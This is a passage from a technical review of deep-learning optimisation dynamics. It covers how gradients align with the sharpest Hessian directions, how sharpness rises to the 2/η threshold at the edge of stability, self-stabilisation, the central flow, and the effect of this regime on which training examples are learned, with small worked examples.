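The two interpretations of alignment lead to opposite advice about optimisers. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested a version of Newton's method that saves computation by working only in the top subspace. It divides each gradient component there by its eigenvalue and ignores the bulk. On the valley with eigenvalues 1,000 and 1, the first full-batch step sets x to zero, and later steps change nothing. With the noisy gradient, each step replaces x with ∓0.1y, which raises the loss to about 5.5y², seven times its level under ordinary noisy descent.

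If lasting progress happens in the bulk, an optimiser should take longer steps there. With a learning rate of 0.01 along y and 0.0001 along x, y halves in about 70 steps instead of 6,900. *BSFA*, which finds its top subspace from recent gradients, applies this idea by scaling the top and bulk parts of each update differently. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* also tries to speed up movement along flat directions. Song and colleagues found that momentum and Adam both lengthen the bulk part of the update, which may explain some of their speed.

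Bulk steps can be lengthened only so far, because longer steps also amplify the noise in the bulk, and the steepest bulk direction has its own stability threshold. If a steep direction were misclassified as bulk, training would soon diverge. In the example, a learning rate of 0.01 along x would multiply x by −9 at every step.

### Small subspaces in which training works

Some networks do learn in their top subspace. According to Song and colleagues, Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari, Jiaoyang Huang and Aukosh Jagannath proved in 2024 that SGD aligns with the top subspace in multiclass logistic regression and in a two-layer network learning XOR, a classification task that no linear classifier can solve because the answer depends on whether two features agree. In a related 2024 result, Can Yaras and colleagues proved that when a deep linear network recovers a low-rank matrix, the learning in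 each layer stays within a fixed low-dimensional subspace.

These proofs do not conflict with the projection experiments. Song and colleagues point out that the proofs cover settings in which the gradient aligns with the top subspace even when gradient descent takes small, stable steps, which did not happen in their own networks. The two-point classifier of Gur-Ari and colleagues is similar to the provable cases, because the only directions with any curvature are those that separate its classes. The practical networks differ because they can still reduce their loss a great deal along directions of low curvature.

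In many other experiments, networks train successfully in a small subspace chosen without using the top eigenvectors. Several groups have used random subspaces. Tao Li and colleagues first trained ResNet8 on photographs normally, recorded its weights along the way, and took the 15 directions that best captured the recorded path. They then trained the network in only those 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. Song and colleagues note that in the two-parameter valley this procedure would pick a direction close to y, which runs along the valley floor, while the top eigenvector is x.

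*A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026) compares several ways of choosing a subspace on handwritten digits, with ranks of 64, 16 and 4. Keeping the directions that hold most of the current gradient and choosing directions at random both worked better than the older practice of updating one block of weights at a time. Since random directions also did well in this comparison, success in a small subspace is weak evidence that its particular directions are special.

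Papers use the word "bulk" for different subspaces. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) studies how a small change to a network's initial weights affects its final weights. Training amplifies the change in some directions, shrinks it in others, and leaves it almost unchanged in the rest, which the paper calls the bulk. Restricting training to about 750 of the amplified directions, or about 1,000 of the shrunken ones, did little harm to the final test loss, but restricting it to the bulk made progress impossible. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' opposite finding, because their bulk consists of the directions in which the Hessian has low curvature, and these need not be the directions that training leaves almost unchanged.

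The study of physics-informed networks ranks eigenvectors by their share of the gradient, so the subspace it selects can include shallow ones. A network could therefore train well in that subspace without learning anything along the steepest directions. The ranking also depends on gradient noise. In the two-parameter valley, y would rank first after a hundred full-batch steps, but x would nearly always rank first with the noisy gradient.

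## How sharpness rises during training and why it stops near 2/η

The curvature of a neural network's loss changes as the parameters move, so a learning rate that is stable at the start may not stay stable. When a small network trains by full-batch gradient descent, its sharpness usually climbs to the stability threshold, 2/η, and then stays close to it, while the loss oscillates but keeps falling over longer periods. Researchers call the climb progressive sharpening and the phase after it the edge of stability. They can explain fairly well why sharpness stops near 2/η, but their explanation of why it rises is much less complete.

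### The climb and the plateau

Cohen and colleagues documented both the rise in sharpness and its stop near 2/η in 2021. Their main test network had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and classified 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. They first trained it on the squared-error loss with a learning rate of 2/600, which puts the threshold 2/η at 600, too high for this network's sharpness to reach. After a brief dip, sharpness rose until the network classified 99% of its training images correctly.

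They then raised the learning rate to 0.01, which lowers the threshold to 200. When sharpness reached 200, they saved the top eigenvector and tracked the network's position along it. The position oscillated with growing amplitude, as it would on an unstable quadratic. For about 200 steps the oscillations were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling, but then the loss spiked. Gradient descent would have diverged on a quadratic, but the network recovered, and its loss kept falling unevenly while its sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

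One experiment tested whether the learning rate was holding sharpness down or sharpness had simply finished rising. The network was trained at a learning rate of 2/200 until sharpness settled at the threshold of 200. At step 6,000, the learning rate was cut to 2/300, and sharpness immediately began to rise again, then stopped at 300. The larger learning rate had therefore been keeping the network out of the sharper regions it was heading for.

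Runs of this network at different learning rates follow the path of gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, until sharpness reaches each run's own 2/η. A learning rate therefore avoids the edge only if 2/η is above the highest sharpness anywhere on the path. Training at such a low learning rate can require many more steps. In VGG, a much larger image classifier, sharpness along the gradient-flow path rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A stable learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with the 329 steps it took at a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5.

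The same pattern appeared in eleven small architectures, deep linear networks, a small regression network and a transformer trained on text. The next few eigenvalues also rose to about 2/η. Sharpness rose less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and in some networks it never reached 2/η. With cross-entropy, sharpness usually dropped at the end of training because the curvature of the loss falls as the network's predictions become more confident. A late fall in λ₁ therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has moved somewhere meaningfully flatter.

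Part of this account comes from earlier work on mini-batch training. *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2018) tracked the largest eigenvalues in a four-layer convolutional network and in ResNet-32. The eigenvalues grew in the first epochs, peaked, and levelled off or fell. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch made the peak lower and earlier. In a full-batch run of ResNet-32 on about 2,500 photographs, the eigenvalues grew until accuracy suddenly dropped.

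Jastrzębski and colleagues also restarted the smaller network after four epochs with altered updates. When they removed the part of each update along the top eigenvector, the loss fell about as far as usual but the network ended up in a sharper region. When they kept only that part, the network ended up in a flatter region and the loss rose. Movement along the top eigenvector was evidently limiting the sharpness, although it did not help reduce the loss. Cohen and colleagues credit a 2020 follow-up by Jastrzębski's group with conjecturing both progressive sharpening and the edge of stability, though the follow-up included no full-batch experiments.

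### Runs in which sharpness falls first

The brief early dip in sharpness can be much larger. In *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023) trained ReLU networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied the scale of the initial weights. In a typical run, sharpness fell for the first few steps, stayed roughly level, rose to 2/η and then oscillated there. With larger initial weights, it fell and never got back to 2/η, even when the loss was below 0.00001. With μP scaling, which makes a wide network's initial output close to zero, there was no early fall at small learning rates.

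At a high learning rate, sharpness can fall early for a different reason. If the initial sharpness is well above 2/η, the loss jumps in the first few steps and the network moves to a flatter region, which is called a catapult. The loss curve distinguishes the two kinds of fall, because at low learning rates the loss decreases throughout.

Kalra and colleagues reproduce the whole sequence with a two-layer linear network trained on one example. Write z for the output, r for the output minus the target, and K for the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues), which they use as a stand-in for sharpness. With an input of length 1 and the simplest scaling, one step of gradient descent gives

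r → r(1 − ηK + η²rz)
K → K − 4ηrz + η²r²K

At low learning rates, the sign of the term −4ηrz determines whether K rises or falls. When the target is positive, K rises if the output is positive but too small, because rz is negative, and falls if the output is negative, because rz is positive. In this network K is also a sum of squared weights, up to scaling, so a network whose output starts with the wrong sign has to shrink its weights before it can grow them. On the way it passes near the point where all weights are zero. That point is a saddle, so the gradient near it is small and progress slows, which produces the plateau.

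The smallest case is the earlier network with output ab and target 1, with its weights renamed x and y. Along the gradient-flow path from (1, −0.5), K falls from 1.25 to 0.75 as the output reaches zero, then rises to 2.14 at the minimum of the loss. The sharpness falls from 2.66 to just under 1, then also rises to 2.14. K and the sharpness reach their lowest values at different points on the path, so K only roughly tracks the sharpness away from the minima of the loss. Kalra's group found that the size of the weights also falls and then rises in larger networks, as the model predicts.

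For a target of T, the model also has a critical learning rate of 1/T. With the same scaling, the flattest minimum has sharpness 2T, so even that minimum is unstable when η exceeds 1/T. The network then oscillates indefinitely around the minima. As η increases further, it cycles among two values, then four, then eight, and eventually behaves chaotically. Two-layer linear networks trained on 5,000 random examples did the same, but on real photographs the sharpness only filled broad bands.

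The one-example model explains why initial weights matter so much and why a network may never reach the edge. But it does not reproduce the most important feature of the edge, a loss that keeps falling, because it has none of the thousands of stable directions in which a real network can keep learning. Its curvature also depends only on the size of the weights, whereas a deep network's curvature depends on the layers' directions as well.

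### Layers that come into line

Suppose each of two layers stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks the other to a tenth. If the second layer shrinks the direction that the first stretches, no signal grows. If both layers stretch the same direction, a signal along it grows a hundredfold, although neither layer has become stronger. A network this sensitive also has high curvature, because a small change in an early layer changes the output a lot.

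Lowell and Kastner (2024), in *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, argue that sharpness rises mainly because the layers' Jacobians align. (A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how small changes in its input affect its output.) They trained 368 networks with six layers of width 512, using a solver that follows gradient flow closely and so avoids the edge of stability. They then wrote the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian's Gauss–Newton part as a product of factors and measured how much each factor grew.

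Sharpness increased by up to 5.45 times. The factor for alignment between layers increased by up to 28.97 times, the layer strength factor by at most 3.93 times, and no other factor by more than 2.12 times. These are maxima over many runs, so multiplying them does not give the growth in any single run. Peak alignment increased with training set size.

The measurements show what changes inside the network, but not why gradient descent aligns the layers. Lowell and Kastner also calculate what would have happened without the increase in alignment, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. With cross-entropy, their bound guarantees stability only for learning rates below 0.0006, because it still allows a sharpness of about 3,300. It does not establish that the networks would have avoided the edge of stability at an ordinary learning rate such as 0.01.

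### An identity that brings in 2/η

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, takes a route that does not depend on the architecture. Let d be one step of gradient descent, and let c be the directional curvature along d, averaged over the step with more weight near its start. The change in loss is then exactly

−½‖d‖²(2/η − c)

The loss falls if c is below 2/η and rises if it is above. Add up the changes over a run, and the loss terms cancel except for the first and the last. Writing E for the sum of all the squared step lengths, this gives

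average of c = 2/η − 2(initial loss − final loss)/E

where longer steps count for more in the average. The loss can only fall so far. So if the network keeps moving and E keeps growing, the average has to approach 2/η. With η = 0.01 and a total fall in loss of 1, the average curvature is 180 when E is 0.1, and 198 when E is 1.

Litman presents this as the reason that training is forced towards 2/η from any starting point. The theorem assumes a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU networks, and its conclusion depends on E becoming large. In a stable run at a low learning rate, the steps soon shrink, E stays close to η times the fall in loss, and the average curvature is far below 2/η. The identity still holds in such a run, but it does not force the curvature towards 2/η. It shows that a network that keeps taking substantial steps must take them at a curvature of about 2/η, but not why a network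 comes to do so, so progressive sharpening still needs a separate explanation. Litman also notes that the theorems do not predict how long curvature stays near the threshold or how the loss falls there.

### How instability lowers the sharpness

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2023) takes the rise in sharpness as given and explains why it stops. The analysis starts at a point where the sharpness S has just reached 2/η. The top Hessian eigenvector at that point is u, the distance the network has since moved along u is p, and the amount by which S exceeds 2/η is q.

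1. **Sharpening.** While p is small, a step of −η∇L changes the sharpness by −η∇L·∇S. Let α = −∇L·∇S. Progressive sharpening means that α is positive, so q increases by ηα at each step.
2. **Growing oscillation.** Along u, the network behaves as it would on a quadratic with curvature 2/η + q, so p → −(1 + ηq)p. Once q is positive, p changes sign at every step and grows. With η = 0.01 and q = 2, it grows by 2% per step, or tenfold in 116 steps.
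3. **The push.** Being a distance p up the side of the valley adds ½Sp² to the loss. The network can reduce that cost by moving to where the valley is less steep, so the gradient gains an extra term, ½p²∇S. The next step then lowers the sharpness by ½ηβp², where β = ‖∇S‖².
4. **Return to stability.** When p² exceeds 2α/β, the push outweighs the sharpening and S falls. It continues to fall until q is negative, at which point p starts to shrink. The push fades, and sharpening takes over again.

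The extra term in step 3 is the cubic part of the Taylor expansion, ½p²∇³L(u,u), where ∇³L contains the third derivatives of the loss. It equals ½p²∇S because S = uᵀHu, and turning u slightly makes no first-order difference to that expression when u is already the direction of greatest curvature. Since p is squared, the pushes from the two sides of the valley add up, whereas the movements along u cancel. Together the four stages give

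p → −(1 + ηq)p
q → q + η(α − ½βp²)

These equations resemble a predator-prey model. Excess sharpness makes the oscillation grow, which then reduces the sharpness. The two balance when q = 0 and p² = 2α/β. Averaged over the oscillation, the network moves approximately as if it were minimising the loss with sharpness capped at 2/η.

Damian and colleagues tested a fuller version of these equations on a three-layer perceptron, a three-layer convolutional network and a two-layer transformer, all trained with squared error. The equations predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path well. After a few cycles, the networks settled near the balance point. Some other runs, especially those with logistic loss, needed a more general version of the equations.

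The derivation assumes that α is positive along the constrained path and that only one eigenvalue is near 2/η. The proof also covers only a limited number of steps. In practice, several eigenvalues reach this threshold one after another, and the motion then becomes much more erratic.

### The feedback in two parameters

The push is easy to see in the two-weight network from above, whose loss is L = ½(1 − xy)². At any minimum, xy = 1, and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and x² + y². With the error written as e = 1 − xy, gradient descent is

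x → x + ηey
y → y + ηex

In this example, η = 0.25, so the threshold 2/η is 8, and training starts at (3, 0.3). Gradient flow from there would reach a minimum with sharpness of about 9.1, which is too sharp for this learning rate. The last column of the table gives the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from each point.

| Step | x | y | Error | Sharpness of the nearby minimum |
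|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 0.300 | 0.10 | 9.13 |
| 1 | 3.008 | 0.375 | −0.13 | 9.13 |
| 2 | 2.996 | 0.279 | 0.16 | 9.12 |
| 3 | 3.007 | 0.402 | −0.21 | 9.10 |
| 4 | 2.986 | 0.245 | 0.27 | 9.08 |
| 8 | 2.918 | 0.118 | 0.65 | 8.73 |
| 10 | 2.826 | 0.045 | 0.87 | 8.23 |
| 11 | 2.836 | 0.662 | −0.88 | 7.86 |
| 12 | 2.691 | 0.040 | 0.89 | 7.51 |
| 13 | 2.700 | 0.640 | −0.73 | 7.16 |
| 16 | 2.548 | 0.270 | 0.31 | 6.72 |
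| 20 | 2.547 | 0.368 | 0.06 | 6.66 |

The error grows by about 28% per step at first, peaks at 0.89 and then decays. The run settles at about (2.55, 0.39), where the sharpness is 6.66.

The steep direction is almost parallel to the y axis, so y oscillates much more than x. Each step changes x by ηey. x rises only slightly when e is positive, because y is then small, and falls by more when e is negative, because y is then large. Between steps 10 and 12, for example, x rises by 0.010 and then falls by 0.145. The oscillation therefore reduces x, and sharpness, which is mostly x², falls with it.

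Gonon, Mușat and colleagues (2026), in *minimal sharpness and l2 norm at stable learning rates*, show that for this loss each step multiplies x² − y² by exactly 1 − η²e². The sharpness of the nearby minimum depends only on x² − y², so a larger error e, of either sign, lowers that sharpness faster. Gradient flow leaves x² − y² unchanged, so this sharpness falls only because the steps are finite.

The run ends at a sharpness of 6.66 instead of 8 because the oscillation is still large when the nearby minimum becomes stable, around step 11, and it keeps lowering the sharpness until it dies away. Nothing raises the sharpness again, because the gradient is zero at every minimum of this loss, and so α is zero too. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that matrix factorisation and two-layer networks often finish well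 below 2/η in this way, while deep networks finish just below it. Zhu and colleagues had to construct a special function to get a final sharpness that close to 2/η.

The run also shows that Litman's identity gives little information about the end of training. The squared step lengths add up to about 2.7 and the loss falls by only 0.005 overall, so the weighted average curvature along the steps is 7.996, almost exactly the threshold. The network nevertheless settles at a sharpness of 6.66.

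Other starting points usually lead to even flatter minima. Gonon and colleagues started runs from a fine grid of points within distance 3 of the origin. The median final sharpness stayed close to 2, the lowest possible value, at every stable learning rate they tried. Very few runs spent their late steps near the edge until η passed 0.9. At η = 1 the threshold 2/η is 2, which agrees with the critical learning rate in the one-example model.

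### The rival account: eigenvectors that turn

Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, propose that instability ends because the top eigenvectors rotate. They too start from a product of two parameters, but with the minimum where the product is zero. The top eigenvector rotated towards the parameter with the higher curvature at stable learning rates, but at first rotated away from it at unstable ones.

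Wang and Roberts then trained a perceptron on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, by full-batch gradient descent. As the loss approached a spike, all the leading eigenvectors gradually turned away from their earlier directions. When they cut the learning rate to a fifth of its value in the middle of an instability, the eigenvectors immediately began to turn back. After an instability ended, the individual eigenvectors had changed, but the subspace they spanned was largely the same.

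Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, follow one instability. Sharpness reached the threshold at step 131 and fell abruptly around step 149, and training was stable again by step 154. They conjecture that the turning eigenvectors let the network find a flatter orientation "seemingly by chance". They also found that α was often negative during instabilities, whereas self-stabilisation assumes it is positive.

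Neither observation is strong evidence against self-stabilisation. The push is proportional to p², and p grows exponentially, so most of the fall in sharpness should come in a short burst. In the two-parameter run, five-sixths of it comes between steps 7 and 15. Damian's group assumes α is positive on the constrained path, in the middle of the valley. Wang and Roberts measured it at the network's actual position on the valley's side, where the gradient already includes the push. Under the same theory, −∇L·∇S should turn negative there once p² exceeds 2α/β.

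The amount of turning does not settle the matter either. In the two-parameter run, the top eigenvector turns by 24 degrees between steps 11 and 12, but by only 2.4 degrees between the minimum near the start and the one where the run settles. Most of the apparent rotation comes from the run oscillating between the two sides of the valley. A rotation also cannot lower λ₁ by itself, because λ₁ is the maximum curvature over all directions. If λ₁ falls, the curvature along the old top eigenvector must have fallen at least as far. In this run, that curvature drops from 9.13 to 6.65, so the valley has become shallower.

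The two accounts differ about what moves the network to the flatter region, and measurements can test this difference. Averaging two successive positions cancels most of the oscillation. At that midpoint, automatic differentiation can compute ∇S as the gradient of uᵀHu with u held fixed. Half the distance between the two positions, measured along u, gives p. Self-stabilisation then predicts that each step will change the sharpness by η(α − ½βp²). If the measured changes match this prediction through the whole spike, the rotation adds nothing to the explanation. If sharpness falls much faster than predicted, and does so when the eigenvectors are also turning at the midpoints, the rotation account gains support.

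A more decisive test would intervene on two copies of the network during an instability. In the first copy, it would remove from every update the component along ∇S, after subtracting from ∇S its part along u so that the oscillation is untouched. In the second, the control, it would remove the component along a random direction. If recovery depends on self-stabilisation, the control should recover normally and the first copy should not recover. If turning eigenvectors are enough, both should recover. In the two-parameter example, the intervention amounts to holding x near 3, which leaves a quadratic in y with curvature 9, on which gradient descent diverges.

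In a different intervention, Wang and Roberts found that suppressing updates along every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 2/η restored stability, and that allowing only those updates caused instability. Both accounts predict this result because both begin with the oscillation. The proposed test would be most informative when several eigenvalues exceed 2/η at once, since Damian's derivation does not cover that case and the top eigenvectors can then rotate most among themselves.

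## Separating progress on the loss from the effect of sharpness

At the edge of stability, most of the gradient lies along the top eigenvectors while the loss keeps falling, so it is tempting to conclude that sharpness drives training. That could mean at least three things, and each needs its own measurement:

- Steps along the sharpest directions lower the loss. To test this, confine the updates to the top subspace and see whether the loss keeps falling.
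- Sharpness limits which paths are stable. To test this, change the learning rate at a saved checkpoint, which moves the threshold, and see whether the network takes a different path.
- The oscillation pushes the network towards lower sharpness. To test this, measure the size of the oscillation and the gradient of the sharpness, and check whether together they predict how the sharpness changes.

In 2021, Cohen's group found that sharpness rose again after they cut the learning rate, which is good evidence that the learning rate limits sharpness. Tests of self-stabilisation support the claim that oscillation pushes sharpness down. Neither result measures how much the limit and this push reduce progress on the loss. Measuring this requires removing the oscillation from the calculation while keeping its lasting effect.

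### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, do this by following the average position of the network over a short stretch of training. Call that average w. If only one eigenvalue has reached 2/η, the network's actual position is w + pu, where u is the top eigenvector and p is the displacement along it. The gradient at the actual position is then approximately

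∇L(w) + pSu + ½p²∇S

where S and ∇S are the sharpness and its gradient at w, and the last term is the push from self-stabilisation. Averaged over time, the middle term vanishes and the push remains. Writing σ² for the average of p², and counting time in steps, the average position follows

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

This equation is the central flow. Its only unknown is σ², and the observed plateau in sharpness is enough to fix it. By the chain rule, the sharpness changes at the rate

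dS/dt = −η(∇L·∇S + ½σ²‖∇S‖²)

For S to stay at 2/η, this rate has to be zero, so

σ² = −2∇L·∇S / ‖∇S‖²

This is the balance point 2α/β from the theory of self-stabilisation. It makes sense only under progressive sharpening, when ∇L·∇S is negative. If the dot product is positive, the network leaves the edge of stability, σ² is zero, and the equation becomes ordinary gradient flow.

Putting σ² back into the equation removes from ∇L exactly the part that lies along ∇S. The network moves down the loss as gradient flow would, except that it cannot move in the direction that changes the sharpness. If φ is the angle between ∇L and ∇S, the loss at the average position changes at the rate

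dL/dt = ∇L·dw/dt = −η‖∇L‖²(1 − cos²φ)

Without the limit on sharpness, the loss would change at a rate of −η‖∇L‖². A cosine of −0.6 leaves 64% of this rate, and a cosine of −0.1 leaves 99%. At −1 progress stops, because the only way to lower the loss is to raise the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of eigenvalues at the edge of stability, the loss never rises along the central flow and never falls faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point.

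### Why the gradient still looks aligned

A surface with three parameters shows how this works. Let p be the position across a valley, and let y and z be two positions along it:

L = ½(200 + 100y)p² − 0.06y − 0.08z

Raising either y or z lowers the loss, but raising y also makes the valley steeper. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200, which is the sharpness of the valley floor at y = 0. One step of gradient descent is

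p → −(1 + y)p
y → y + 0.0006 − 0.5p²
z → z + 0.0008

On the valley floor, ∇L is (0, −0.06, −0.08) and ∇S is (0, 100, 0), so the cosine between them is −0.6 and the formula gives σ² = 0.0012. Gradient descent matches this value. If it starts at y = 0 and p = 0.0346 (p² = 0.0012), the two changes to y cancel, so y stays at zero while p alternates between ±0.0346 and z rises steadily. The loss falls by 0.000064 per step, which is 64% of the 0.0001 that gradient flow would achieve.

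The gradient at the network's actual position gives a very different impression from the gradient halfway between two successive positions:

| | At the actual position | At the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient along p, y and z | ±6.93, 0, −0.08 | 0, −0.06, −0.08 |
| Alignment fraction f, for k = 1 | Over 0.999 | 0 |
| First-order estimate of the fall in loss per step | 0.48 | 0.0001 |
| Actual fall in loss per step | 0.000064 | 0.000064 |

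The difference comes from the term pSu. Since S is about 2/η, this term has length of about (2/η)|p|. At η = 0.01, a displacement of 0.01 adds a component of length 2 to the gradient. That component reverses at the next step, so it contributes nothing to the network's net movement. However, any measurement of f at a single position includes it in full. Here the first-order estimate at the actual position is about 7,500 times too large.

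The oscillation also raises the loss by σ²/η on average, or 0.12 in this example. The training curve is therefore the loss at the average position, which falls steadily, plus the increase from the oscillation, which can grow or shrink.

### How well the central flow predicts real runs

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six small architectures, including a convolutional network, a transformer and Mamba, a newer sequence model. They trained the image networks on a subset of CIFAR-10 and the others on a sorting task. In one run, a vision transformer trained with η = 0.01 reached a sharpness of 200 at about step 2,900. After that, the network stayed close to the central flow but kept moving away from gradient flow. Just after step 2,900, the central flow briefly fit worse than gradient flow, because it applies the sharpness penalty at once, while a real oscillation takes time to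 grow.

A second eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 3,600. The full version of the flow handles such cases by replacing σ² with a matrix that describes the oscillation in several directions. When three eigenvalues were at the edge, the displacements along their eigenvectors looked erratic, but the matrix accurately predicted their average squared values. The flow also predicted the smoothed training loss.

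These successes matter more than the flat line at 2/η, which the flow has by construction. Its predictions of the oscillation's size, the path and the smoothed loss could have been wrong, and sometimes they were. The flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows. Large spikes in the loss can also make it inaccurate, and on some tasks small errors in the predicted oscillation accumulate. Spikes and accumulating errors both seem to be more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

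The derivation is not a proof. It assumes that p changes much faster than everything else, ignores the sharpness's own fluctuations around 2/η, and takes progressive sharpening as given. Cohen (2026) labels it "Not rigorous!" in the slides for a May 2026 talk, *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*

*Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) removes one of the weaker steps by deriving the sharpness of 2/η instead of imposing it. The paper follows the mean and spread of a large set of training runs, and finds that the spread along u grows when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrinks when it is below. The only steady state with any oscillation therefore has a sharpness of 2/η. Its σ² is that of the central flow plus a correction proportional to η, which depends on how the sharpness curves along the network's path. A run may keep cycling around this steady state instead of settling into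 it. The theory is also an approximation, and it fails when the distribution of the runs is far from a bell curve.

### Projecting the updates at the edge

The paper that projects mini-batch updates onto the top and bulk subspaces also does this for full-batch gradient descent at the edge of stability. The perceptron was the same, with η = 0.1 and therefore a stability threshold of 20. As the sharpness reached 20, χ for the top ten eigenvectors rose close to 1, even without mini-batch noise. The run was then split at step 2,500. The loss stopped improving when only the top part of each update was kept, but fell as fast as in ordinary training when only the bulk part was kept.

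The top part of the update also did not reduce the loss under sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser designed to lower sharpness by computing each gradient a short distance uphill from the network's position.

These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that steps along the sharpest directions make lasting progress. In the three-parameter valley, lasting progress comes from z, which top-only updates never change. The loss might still fall once after the split, as the oscillation dies out, so the long-run trend is better evidence than the first few dozen steps.

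Bulk-only training matches the speed of ordinary training, but this does not show that the limit on sharpness is unimportant, because bulk-only updates largely remove that limit. In the three-parameter valley, they would stop p from oscillating and growing. Nothing would then hold y down, and the sharpness would climb past 200 without causing any instability along p. A bulk-only run can therefore reach the same loss by a sharper path, which a plot of the loss alone would not show.

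### A network that oscillates on an irrelevant input

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, prove much of this for a network with two inputs and three weights. The target is simply the second input. The first input is irrelevant but much larger, with a variance V₁ of at least 100, while the variance V₂ of the second is at most 1/V₁. The network multiplies the inputs by b₁ and b₂, adds the results and multiplies the sum by a, so the loss is

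L = ½V₁(ab₁)² + ½V₂(ab₂ − 1)²

Fitting the target requires ab₂ = 1. Gradient descent moves ab₂ toward 1 by raising both a and b₂. But a also amplifies the irrelevant input, so raising it increases the sharpness, which is approximately V₁a². Once the sharpness passes 2/η, b₁ starts to oscillate, and the oscillation pushes a back down.

In Liu and colleagues' main simulation, with V₁ = 100, V₂ = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the loss spikes repeatedly and the sharpness oscillates around 40. They prove that b₂ nevertheless increases at every step. The spikes come from the first term of the loss, which concerns only the irrelevant input. The second term also fluctuates slightly, because a does. When they fix a at its threshold value, where a² = 2/(V₁η), the second term falls at every step. They prove upper and lower bounds on how fast it falls, which hold until b₂ is halfway to its final value.

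The speed is easy to estimate. With a² at its threshold value, each step multiplies the remaining error, 1 − ab₂, by

1 − ηV₂a² = 1 − 2V₂/V₁

In the simulation, the error therefore shrinks by 0.02% per step and halves in about 3,500 steps. The learning rate doesn't affect this speed, because a higher one makes each step longer but forces a to be smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly. In this network, the limit on sharpness determines how fast b₂ can reach the value set by the loss.

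The separation is so clean partly because the setup was designed to produce it. The network is linear and has only one hidden unit, b₁ is clipped to prevent odd behaviour, and the oscillating input was chosen to be useless. In a real dataset, the features that cause the oscillation may be useful for some examples.

### Which examples gain from the edge

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested this by splitting each run into two copies when the sharpness first reached 2/η. Their network had two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units and learned to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 photographs, using squared error and full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.01. One copy continued unchanged at the edge. They halved the learning rate of the other, which raised its threshold from 200 to 400, so it left the edge and trained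 stably until its sharpness reached 400.

They followed four groups of 50 images:

| Group | What the images are | Loss fell faster |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers | Typical images of their class | Away from the edge |
| Boundary points | Images that resemble both classes | Away from the edge |
| Input outliers | Typical images that they altered to lie far from the other class | At the edge |
| Output outliers | Typical images to which they gave the wrong label | At the edge |

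These are medians over five runs. A lower learning rate slows training, so the copies were compared at equal values of η times the number of steps. Even without this adjustment, a difference in speed alone would not produce this pattern if ordinary descent lowers the loss of every group, because every group would then have a higher loss in the slower copy.

Kwag and colleagues attribute the pattern to the push towards lower sharpness. If ℓ is the average loss of one group, the push changes it at a rate proportional to −∇ℓ·∇S. The push speeds up learning for a group if moving towards lower sharpness also lowers that group's loss, and slows it if the move raises that loss. But the average of ∇ℓ over all the training examples is ∇L, and ∇L·∇S is negative whenever the push is active, so the push must slow learning on average. The factor 1 − cos²φ describes this average slowdown, which is divided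 unevenly among the examples. The four groups make up only 2% of the data, so the speedups and slowdowns among them need not balance.

Two control experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers shifted the input outliers by the same distance as before, but in random directions instead of a shared one. The group's gradient no longer aligned with the top eigenvector, and the group's advantage largely disappeared. In the second, they switched to cross-entropy loss. The gradients of confidently classified images shrank, and only the mislabelled images benefited from training at the edge of stability.

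Which group gains also depends on the data. With cats and dogs, it was the boundary points, until the researchers moved the input outliers much further away. In the residual network they tested, it was mainly the mislabelled images.

The weak point is how they measured alignment. Their theory concerns ∇ℓ·∇S, but they mostly measured the squared alignment between ∇ℓ and the top eigenvector u. That is a fair substitute only if ∇S lies mostly along u. Squaring also discards the sign, so a high value can show that the push strongly affects a group, but not whether it helps. They also describe the network's net movement at the edge as mainly along u, which is hard to reconcile with the failure of top-only updates. Their derivation doesn't depend on this description, because it attributes the lasting effect to movement along −∇S.

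### Does sharpness only constrain?

One simple reading of the evidence so far is that the loss drives training and sharpness only constrains it. This fits gradient descent at any one moment, since the central flow is the loss gradient with one part removed, the loss at the average position keeps falling, and movement along the sharpest directions mostly cancels out. Cohen adds that gradient descent works because its own oscillations keep the curvature small, not because the curvature happens to be small.

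The word "only" is the problem, because the constraint also affects what the network learns. In the two-input network, it changes the weights but not the final function. If the run ends at the threshold, a is about 0.63 and b₂ about 1.58 with η = 0.05, or 0.45 and 2.24 with η = 0.1, and ab₂ is 1 in both cases. In the experiment with cars and trucks, however, the two copies made different progress on the same images, so they computed different functions. Early signs suggest that this also matters after training. On cats and dogs, staying at the edge made the network harder to fool with small malicious changes to boundary images when the boundary images were the group that gained, but easier to fool with such changes when the outliers gained instead. Each of these results comes from a single run.

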